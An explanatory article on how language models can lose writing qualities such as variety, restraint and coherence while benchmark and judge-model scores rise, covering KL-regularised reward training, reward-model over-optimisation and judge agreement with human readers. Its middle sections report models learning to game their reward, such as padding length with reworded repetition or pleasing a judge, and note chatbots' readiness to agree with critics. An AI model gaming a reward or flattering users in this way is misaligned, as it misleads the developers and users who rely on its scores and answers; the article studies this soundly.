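# How to measure the loss of AI capabilities that automated evaluators cannot score

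## What does it mean for a model to lose an ability that no automated evaluator can score?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a new version every few months, and they mostly use automated scores to show that it beats the last one. To produce these scores, a program checks the model's answers against a key or runs its code, or a second model grades its text. Some qualities of writing have no such score, so a new version's writing can get worse in these ways while every published score goes up. The first sign of the decline is then usually a complaint from a reader.

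OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a well-known case. At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about users who found the model's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released eleven months earlier. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. Users had already been complaining for weeks, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

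Altman's admission was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He described a deliberate choice, and the comparison was with GPT-4.5, which came before GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, presented it as an accident that had left the new version worse than the previous one. Altman did not say how much worse the writing was, which kinds of writing were affected, or whether a careful prompt would restore the old standard. According to an unsigned summary of the event, Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), he described good writing as clear thought more than beautiful prose. If that is accurate, he had plain exposition in mind at least as much as style.

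When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it reported no measurement of the model's prose. The benchmark appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) has forty rows of results, in areas such as coding, science, mathematics, vision and tool use. None of them tests prose, and none includes GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, beats its predecessor in every row that gives a figure for both. OpenAI also had human experts compare the model's presentations, spreadsheets and other work products with those of professionals, and they rated the model's as good or better in 70.9% of comparisons. The quality of the prose may have swayed some of those experts, but nobody can separate its effect from the overall result.

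OpenAI had used a more suitable test for GPT-4.5, which human testers compared with the older GPT-4o. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that they preferred GPT-4.5 on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries, for what Willison describes in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* as different classes of query. These margins are modest and cover conversation in general, but the same comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 would have measured the loss that Altman conceded.

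OpenAI offered no better evidence of a repair. In March 2026 it claimed "stronger writing" for its next everyday model and supported the claim with one pair of poems. When GPT-5.4 followed, many users said its writing had much improved, according to *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*. Altman conceded in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'* (2026) that OpenAI had "missed the mark on model personality for a while". These accounts of a decline and a recovery, from Altman, OpenAI and users, rest on impressions. The impressions may well be correct, since a chief executive has little reason to invent a defect in his own product, but they don't show how large the decline or the recovery was.

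### How developers build and grade a model

Training has two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the developer trains the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* can continue a sonnet, a court filing or an angry forum thread in the same style, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

*Post-training* turns it into a *tuned model*, the kind people use in a chatbot. Developers usually combine several techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they pick. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer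 uses those predictions to train the tuned model. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must run. OpenAI lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF among the methods behind GPT-4.5.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have another model compare outputs instead. A *judge model* is a language model or trained reward model that scores or ranks outputs in place of a person, and a *judge score* is the number or verdict it gives. Using judge scores as the training signal is called *AI feedback*.

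A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some rules are mechanical, and others depend on a judge model. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a variant of the work-product test above in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaces the human experts. Gemini compares two models' outputs for the same request, and the firm converts the wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 came first with 1428, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399. GPT-5.2 therefore led a ranking of documents, spreadsheets and diagrams even though its own maker regretted its writing. A well-organised spreadsheet can come with clumsy sentences, so a high place in such a ranking is weak evidence about a model's prose.

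### Erosion

From here on, *erosion* means a decline in a model's ability between two versions, on a quality that the scores in use do not detect.

Let *q*(*M*, *p*) be the quality of what model *M* produces in response to instruction *p*, where the quality might be restraint in prose or variety across a hundred answers. Let *p*₀ be a plain request that says nothing about style, so that *q*(*M*, *p*₀) describes the model's *default behaviour*. The model's ability is the highest value of *q*(*M*, *p*) over all the instructions that a competent user might reasonably try. Erosion has taken place between version *A* and version *B* if *B*'s ability is lower than *A*'s and no score in use has dropped as a result. This definition does not require any score to rise.

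"Two versions" can mean a base model and the tuned model made from it, or two successive releases. A loss is easier to explain in the first case, because only post-training differs. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 is of the second kind. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet and attributed much of its quality to more pretraining. If GPT-5.2 was built on a different base model, its weaker prose could come from that base, from post-training that favoured code, or from both. Altman's remark about limited effort is consistent with all three explanations.

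Testers also can't prove that a model has lost an ability, because they can't try every instruction. As Gwern writes in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A hundred bad stories from a model don't prove that it can't write a good one. Any claim of erosion is therefore provisional, and it gets stronger the harder someone has tried and failed to get the old quality out of the new model.

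### Why a score can miss a quality

**Variety is a property of a set of outputs.** Gwern's essay on the chatbots of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 years describes researchers who asked ChatGPT for poems and kept getting rhymed ones, even when they wanted something in the style of Walt Whitman, who mostly did not rhyme. A grader who sees one poem at a time has no reason to mark it down for rhyming unless the request ruled rhyme out. The grader would have to compare the poems to see that they lack variety.

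Most scoring schemes never compare a model's outputs with each other. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark for which each model writes 500 short stories. Each story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a tone. Seven judge models grade each story on sixteen questions, and the model's result is the mean. If a model used one good plot 500 times and only swapped in the new elements, its mean would be high. One of the sixteen questions concerns originality, but a judge that sees only one story cannot detect that the other 499 end the same way. Averaging the scores cannot reveal the repetition either, because each score is for a separate output.

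**Taste, restraint and voice show up in every output, but only skilled readers perceive them reliably.** AI Central's *The Literary Failure of Opus 4.8* criticizes a sentence from a story by Claude Opus 4.8 that begins "He noticed it the way he noticed most things, which was sidelong". It objects that the character could not have observed this about himself, and that the narrator interrupts the scene to explain what sort of person is looking at it. A hurried reader may mistake this for depth. The writer found the earlier Opus 4.6 better in this respect. This is one person's view of a few passages, so it illustrates the quality but does not establish a decline.

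OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) compares two poems about a retiring mailman's last round in Philadelphia, and the older model's poem has the same fault. That poem, by GPT-5.2 Instant, ends by telling the reader that the man's hands tremble from "the tenderness of leaving". The newer model's poem lists what he has carried for forty years, "births, apologies, court summons", and ends with a lid closing. OpenAI prefers the second poem because it builds emotion out of observed detail and does not explain it, and most practised readers of poetry would probably agree. But the second poem also has a mailbox emoji after its last word, which OpenAI's commentary doesn't mention. Two readers can agree on which poem is better and still disagree about how restrained it is, and a scoring rule for restraint would have to settle that disagreement.

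**Coherence can be judged only in long texts.** Every chapter of a detective novel may be excellent even if the narrator finds the missing key in chapter 3 and the solution in chapter 20 depends on nobody ever having found it. A long argument can fail in the same way if it defines a term on page 2 and uses it differently on page 30. The stories in the Mazur benchmark run to 400 or 500 words, which leaves little room for such contradictions.

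Developers publish tests with "long context" in the name, but these mostly measure reading. In the one that OpenAI features for GPT-5.2, testers hide several identical requests in a very long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. With eight such requests in the longest conversations (128,000 to 256,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 77.0% and its predecessor 29.6%. OpenAI takes this large gain in finding text to mean that professionals can work with long documents "while maintaining coherence and accuracy". That claim goes beyond the test, which only required the model to copy one earlier reply. Wilkins quotes a reviewer, Mehul Gupta, who gave GPT-5.2 contracts and mixed notes and found that it "forgot earlier details, contradicted itself". One reviewer's trial does not outweigh a systematic test,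 but they measure different things, and neither tests writing at length.

### What erosion is not

A new model's prose may seem worse because its default behaviour has changed, which is probably the most common alternative to erosion. In that case *q*(*M*, *p*₀) has dropped, but some other instruction still gets the old quality. Gwern argues that chatbots were deliberately tuned to be dull and that the underlying models wrote far better than their default suggested. On that view, the property to examine is *steerability*, meaning how reliably a model departs from its default when a user asks it to. A user can fix a default with a better prompt but cannot fix a lost ability, and one can tell which has happened only through experiments.

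A model's answers may also get worse because of how a company runs it. In April 2026 many users accused Anthropic of degrading Claude Opus 4.6. According to a VentureBeat report that Instapundit's *HMM* reposted, Anthropic employees denied that the company weakens its models to save capacity, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had changed usage limits and the default amount of reasoning. A model that reasons for less time can give worse answers even if its trained parameters haven't changed. Erosion is a difference between two trained models, so a comparison has to hold such settings fixed.

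A model may also never have had the quality it seems to have lost. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's replies in Japanese and Korean can sound "stilted or overly literal". Benchmarks could easily miss this weakness, but to call it a loss, someone would have to show that an earlier version wrote more natural Japanese. Complaints alone cannot show that, and they can increase even when a model has not changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports a study in which voters judged unchanged models more harshly month by month.

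"Cannot score" describes today's evaluators, and some of the three kinds of quality are harder to score than others. Variety goes unscored mainly because most benchmarks grade outputs one at a time; a program can compare 500 stories with one another. Coherence over a whole book is harder, though a judge model that can reliably search a very long text has at least one of the skills it would need. Taste looks hardest, but evaluators may eventually be able to score it too. When the writer at AI Central challenged Opus 4.8 about its "sidelong" sentence, the model explained precisely what was wrong with it. This does not prove that the model would have marked the sentence down unprompted, because the writer had already pointed to the fault and chatbots are quick to agree with a critic. If a later judge model learns to mark down such sentences unprompted, developers will be able to score restraint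 and measure past losses of it, provided that someone has kept the old models or enough of what they wrote.

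## Why do benchmarks and judge scores fail to register the loss?

Developers miss some losses because of how they calculate a score. They cause others by training a model to raise a score, and miss these because they check the result with the same score or one with the same blind spots.

### Averages hide repetition

Averaging separate scores hides repetition, so a model could reuse one good plot throughout the Mazur story benchmark and still get a high mean.

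Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model that always gives the same good answer can do very well on accuracy, win rate (how often a model's answer beats another model's) and pass@N (the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts succeeds). In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small tuned model from Meta, to invent a random person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. An automatic check gave one point for any reply in the right format. The model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time, and each of those replies got full marks if it was correctly formatted.

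Pass@N does fall with a loss of variety when a problem is hard and the model's most common approach fails. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, and raters who prefer a different method 60% to 40%. If a model used coordinates in 40% of its attempts, and those attempts always worked, ten tries would almost certainly include a success. Under the formula in the next part, a typical training setting would cut that share to under 2%, and ten tries would then include a success only about 16% of the time. A maths benchmark could register that loss. Fiction has no equivalent, because there is no single correct story that a repetitive model would keep missing.

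### Training for reward narrows the range of answers

Post-training makes repetition more likely. Developers commonly maximise a model's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the best possible solution to this trade-off:

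π∗(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_base(*y*|*x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is one possible answer. π_base(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the base model gives that answer, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the answer's reward, and π∗(*y*|*x*) is its probability after ideal training. β sets how strongly the reward shifts the probabilities, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. ∝ means "proportional to", so one multiplies each base probability by exp(β · *r*), then divides the results by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

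Suppose a prompt has three acceptable answers, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. At β = 10, their weights are 0.5 × e¹⁰, 0.3 × e⁹ and 0.2 × e⁸. Dividing each by e¹⁰ leaves 0.5, 0.110 and 0.027, which add up to 0.637, so the first answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.637, or 0.78.

| | Reward | Base model | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
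| Answer C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |
| Average reward | | 0.93 | 0.97 | nearly 1.0 |
| Chance that two answers differ | | 62% | 35% | under 1% |

A developer who watches the average reward sees steady improvement, while two of the three acceptable answers all but disappear.

The gap in reward determines how fast this happens. The odds of one answer against another change by a factor of exp(β × gap), so a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7 at β = 10 and by 148 at β = 50. Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of pairwise preferences, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the higher-reward answer only 52.5% of the time. Yet at β = 50, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the lower-reward one less than 1% of the time.

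Slocum and colleagues calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the base model is equally likely to give, a model tuned at β = 10 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Developers typically use settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs may stop well short of it, but Dierking and colleagues found the same tendency in practice. They trained models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values. As they trained for longer or weakened the penalty, that side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers.

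Researchers disagree about the role of the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to it, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity kept falling without the penalty and that the penalty preserved some of it. The two accounts can be reconciled because the penalty both encourages a wide spread of answers and pulls the model back towards what the base model was likely to write. A developer who wants more variety has to accept a stronger pull towards the base model, which may make the model less helpful. At the usual settings, the penalty therefore slows the narrowing but is too weak to prevent it. To address this, Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two effects separately.

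Removing the penalty makes the problem worse. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that a model can then reach the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, even if several others would earn just as much. But *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* also found that the penalty lowers accuracy on the training tasks, so a developer who relies on that accuracy has a reason to remove the penalty.

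Developers often want narrowing, because a factual question should get the same correct answer each time. Raters also make mistakes. They disagree 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably noise, which sharpening removes roughly as a majority vote would. But sharpening does harm when a user asks for a hundred poems, which should differ from one another.

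### The "evaluation blindness" account

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) presents a general theory of such failures. A system is "evaluation-blind" to a failure if every measurement in use gives a value that a healthy system could also produce. One example is collapse under policy optimisation, where reinforcement learning leaves a model with a small range of high-scoring outputs. The reward goes up, the KL divergence levels off and each output scores well. Only a comparison between outputs would reveal the problem, and standard training runs don't include one.

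This is a good argument, and it agrees with the arithmetic above, but Bajaj offers no new evidence for it. The discussion of collapse includes no training runs or measurements of diversity. Bajaj's original analysis of training concerns a coding error in a popular open-source library, which a contributor found by comparing the code with a published specification. The paper also has a dataset of 50 incidents, but these concern deployed products, and 14 of them are composites that Bajaj constructed. The most relevant data, which Bajaj cites from Pandey's work on deployed systems, cover a single case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

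Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that developers would catch if they added the right measurement. Lost variety is the second kind, but a loss of restraint may take a skilled reader to detect.

### When the judge is also the reward

A judge model that grades finished work can overlook a fault. If developers also train on the judge's scores, they can make the fault more common.

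Let *T* be the true quality of an output and *S* its judge score on the same scale. The remainder *R* is the difference between them, so *T* = *S* + *R*. It is high when the judge underrates an output and low when the judge overrates it. Training raises the average of *S*, and what happens to *R* depends on how the two are related among the outputs that the model currently produces. With *S* as the reward in the formula above, the average remainder changes as β increases at the rate

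d E[*R*] / dβ = Cov(*S*, *R*)

The covariance on the right is negative when the judge tends to overrate the outputs it scores highest, and the remainder then falls. Meanwhile, the average judge score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, Var(*S*), so true quality falls whenever Cov(*S*, *R*) is below −Var(*S*).

Suppose a judge rewards vivid detail and doesn't detect overwriting. It gives a plain draft 6 and an ornate draft 7, while a good reader would give them 8 and 7.5. The remainders are 2 and 0.5. If training moves the model from plain drafts to ornate ones, the remainder falls by 1.5 and true quality falls by 0.5, but the developer sees only the judge score, which rises by 1.

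A quality that the judge ignores can survive if it is unrelated to anything the judge rewards, but it will decline if outputs that lack it tend to score higher. Even purely random errors make the judge score rise more than true quality, because training favours outputs that scored well by luck. True quality still improves if the random errors are simple.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward model's score can diverge from the reward it was trained to predict. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised GPT-3 models against those smaller models. The smaller models' reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

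One of their methods was best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward was close to *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*), where *a* and *b* depend on the size of the small reward model and its training data. This curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and then declines. They chose the equation using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The small models were probably overrating some kinds of answer systematically, because simple random errors could not have produced the decline.

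The KL penalty did not help here either, since the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model was no higher with the penalty than without it. The distance is also a poor warning of lost variety. A model that rhymes half its poems can switch to rhyming all of them with a KL divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6.

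*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimisation also in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL budget, which is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain the data allows by only about 40%. Beyond that maximum, further optimisation mostly adds a risk of over-optimisation.

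All three studies used a model as the standard of true quality. They show what can happen when a weaker judge stands in for a stronger one, but they can't reveal faults that the stronger judge also misses. People have to read what the trained model writes to find those faults.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) arranged such a reading in *POLARIS*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write stories, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rubric added points for six qualities and deducted points for ten kinds of fault. With a different judge, GPT-5.4, and the same rubric, the model's score rose from 18.5 before training to 52.1 after. Stories by human authors scored 68.7.

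Two annotators then rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model beat its starting model in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. It won 51.2% against the larger Qwen3.5-27B, effectively a tie. In a separate test judged by Gemini, the trained model's Elo ratings imply higher win rates of about 87% and 68% against the same two models. Training that raised the judge score more than the quality would produce this gap. The gap is weak evidence of that, though, because the two tests used different prompts and the annotators often disagreed, which pulls any win rate towards 50%.

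The annotators' comments are more informative. Annotators found the trained model's language heavy and full of jargon, and they noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions. One complained of "logical incoherence throughout the story" in a piece about a hacker on a first date, which the automated grader had given 15 out of 20 for coherence. While developing the rubric, Rajendhran and colleagues had found that models optimised for its positive qualities wrote purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. This moved a known fault from the remainder into the score, but readers still found the prose overloaded.

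Readers preferred the model trained in POLARIS to the one it came from, so it improved overall, though its restraint may have declined while other qualities got better. The researchers also argue that self-preference can't explain Gemini's high ratings, because Gemini ranked the trained model above itself. But we would expect the same ranking if the model had learned to please Gemini, so it doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

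In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of several thousand words, using separate rewards for length, writing quality and format, and no KL penalty. The model came first on two writing benchmarks, including their own, where its Elo rating was 1447 and the runners-up had 1343. Three human annotators also preferred it to two strong rivals, but by somewhat smaller margins than GPT-4.1 did as judge, partly because the annotators declared more ties.

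The same paper lists habits the model acquired because the reward overrated them. It used stock openings such as "Early morning...", reached the required length by repeating passages with slight rewording, and added sophisticated-sounding terms that contributed nothing. The researchers had penalised repetition from the start, but the penalty could miss reworded passages.

When Rajendhran and colleagues tested LongWriter-Zero on stories, Gemini rated it last of 15, and they describe runaway length and heavy self-repetition. The prompts, competing models and judges all differed from those in the original tests, and no human readers confirmed the low ranking. However, LongWriter-Zero's developers had seen the same fault during training, and the model still ranked first on the developers' benchmarks.

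### Judges share the errors of the models they grade

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models graded other models' answers to questions with known solutions. When the judge and the model agreed on the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Each judge therefore distorted the ranking by overstating the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understating the accuracy of stronger ones. The understatement is a problem for anyone using an older judge to assess a newer model.

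The paper links this pattern to self-preference, the tendency of judge models to favour their own outputs, and suggests that it may extend to other models from the same family. Wu and colleagues left rival OpenAI models out of their GPT-4.1 comparisons to guard against a similar bias, but their own benchmark had no such protection. Its judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which they had also used to build their writing reward, and LongWriter-Zero was trained from the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. A high rating there could reflect good writing, a shared family style or successful training against a close relative of the judge, and the rating alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

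Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. It gives about 3.5 for these ten, which matches the paper's estimate. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. At a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than five independent judges. The seven judges in the Mazur story benchmark would be worth about three, if their errors are as closely correlated.

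Switching to another type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that the two tended to make the same errors. Paying for the vendors' higher tiers did not remove the overlap. The researchers suggest several possible causes, such as overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but they could not tell from their data which of these were responsible.

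None of this work measures shared errors in literary taste, so applying it to prose is an inference. The inference is plausible because a judge that learned from much the same text as the model may well rate the model's stock phrases as natural. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share. For prose, these would be passages that skilled readers have already compared.

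## How well do judge models agree with skilled readers?

Several research groups have collected comparisons of this kind and checked judge models against them. Guessing would match the readers' choices on half of all pairs. General-purpose language models usually match them on 45% to 75%, and a few models trained for judging reach about 80%. These figures depend heavily on who the readers were and who wrote the texts. Few of the readers were professional writers.

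### Texts matched for correctness

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models, two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. The texts range from advertisements to poems. The researchers removed texts that ignored instructions or had bad grammar or factual inconsistencies, and pairs with very different lengths, so that a judge couldn't succeed by spotting errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the texts for creative quality from 0 to 3. The benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

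Four sequence-based reward models, which turn a text directly into a number and are the usual kind in RLHF, picked the annotators' choice in 52.7% of pairs. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, averaged about 65% over English and Chinese pairs. The paper contrasts the first two results with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

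At least one judge can do far better than chance on matched pairs, but reasoning may not be the cause. Reasoning made no consistent difference among the general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without a reasoning mode.

The 52.7% figure also probably reflects a copying error, because two of the four sequence-based models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same English average. The overall average is close to chance, but one of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% of the English pairs right, which is far more than luck would explain.

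Agreement varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poem pairs and 34.8% of script pairs, and *Beyond Correctness* interprets such variation as a sign that judges rely on superficial cues. But the percentages imply only about 25 poem pairs and 23 script pairs, so chance could account for much of the variation. Chance is a less likely explanation for the low script scores, because four other judges agreed with the annotators on less than a quarter of the script pairs, and random guessing would score that low less than 1% of the time. These judges probably had similar preferences in scripts, which the annotators did not share.

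### Popular stories and new stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit votes in place of annotators. Its test has 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written in reply to the same prompt. The "better" story is the one with clearly more upvotes, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Judges that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, but a trained judge that reasoned first did worse, at 72%.

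Upvotes measure what a crowd enjoys. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. A judge model could therefore score well on this test and still be unable to recognize restraint in a story.

The trained judge also did worse on new stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and the worst for each prompt, and 46 crowd-workers compared the two. They chose the story the judge had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. This should have been an easy test, because the judge rated these two stories furthest apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Some of the drop from 78% occurs because single votes are noisier than vote totals, but a developer who relied on the 78% would still overestimate how often the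 judge agrees with readers on stories like these.

### Ratings of separate qualities

A judge model can recognise some qualities of a text and miss others, and a single verdict on which text is better can hide this. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports separate scores for eleven qualities. The study used 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 raters and one judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on each quality without being told who had written them.

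For the stories by people, the researchers measured agreement between the judge and the raters with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The τ was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven qualities. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.31 means that the judge and the raters put two stories in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for a τ of 0.01. The researchers could not distinguish the correlation from zero for surprise, effectiveness, novelty or usefulness.

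The raters saw little difference between the two sets of stories, giving the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a gap well within chance. The judge gave every one of the models' stories a perfect 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value, so these scores could not have shown a regression between those five models. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so it looks more like a bias toward language models' prose in general.

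The study is weaker evidence about skilled readers. Most of the raters were not literary specialists, and each story got only about two ratings. That is too few to establish how surprising a story is, so even an ideal judge's scores would have correlated imperfectly with the ratings. Nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, and anyone who read the human stories in Italian read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made them sound more like the models' stories.

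Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found a judge with the opposite leaning. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 plots by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative. They counted the judge as calling a plot creative only if it rated both logic and originality at 4 or more. By that rule the judge was right 51% of the time, but only three of the 300 plots met the rule, so the result mostly reflects a strict cut-off. The judge was much better at ranking the plots than at classifying them. Its scores averaged 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the others, and if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random model's plot about three times in four.

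The judge model did badly on research ideas, where it had to tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones with similar marks for soundness and presentation. Its accuracy was 54%, and its scores for a paper's contribution correlated only 0.159 with the reviewers' scores. The judges in this study were also unstable, giving consistent results only 40% of the time when the same evaluation was repeated three times. In a separate task, about 20% of verdicts contradicted each other when the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional".

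### Long documents

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on long texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories, that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets with expert judgments. They ran eight judge configurations, with and without a rubric and reference material such as an expert's report. The best combination agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average was 56.4%.

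A rubric raised average agreement on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, tested with part of WritingPreferenceBench, the average stayed near 58% with or without a rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% there without one. Spelling out the criteria seems to help much more for things like coverage than for style and emotional effect.

Many verdicts also depended on which text came first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two creative texts, Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict on 10.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46.0% and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. A judge that picks the same position both times is right once and wrong once, so these pairs pull its average towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4% overall but changed its verdict on 62.0% of pairs, which implies that it was right on about 72% of the remaining pairs. The same calculation gives only about 55% for GPT-5.2.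 Discarding the verdicts that depend on order therefore makes only some judges more useful.

LongJudgeBench comes closest to testing coherence with its scientific surveys, which average nearly 29,000 tokens and which experts ranked for structure. Given a rubric, Qwen3-Max agreed with 80.1% of the experts' preferences, but adding reference material to the rubric lowered agreement to 49.6%. The judge could apparently assess the organisation of a very long document, but only in the right set-up, and a well-organised document can still contradict itself between page 2 and page 30.

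A judge model can also overrate an answer because it is long. One answer of about 12,000 tokens had only a few sentences on the user's question. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

### The 43% claim

The lowest reported figure comes from Surge AI, which says that the automatic grader of EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a popular leaderboard, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". Surge AI does not give the number of comparisons or explain how it calculated the figure, and "as little as" suggests that it is the lowest of several. If there were only 50 comparisons, even an unbiased judge could easily get 43% by chance. Surge AI also sells human evaluation and runs its own leaderboard based on expert writers, which gives it a commercial reason to find fault with automatic grading, so the figure should carry little weight.

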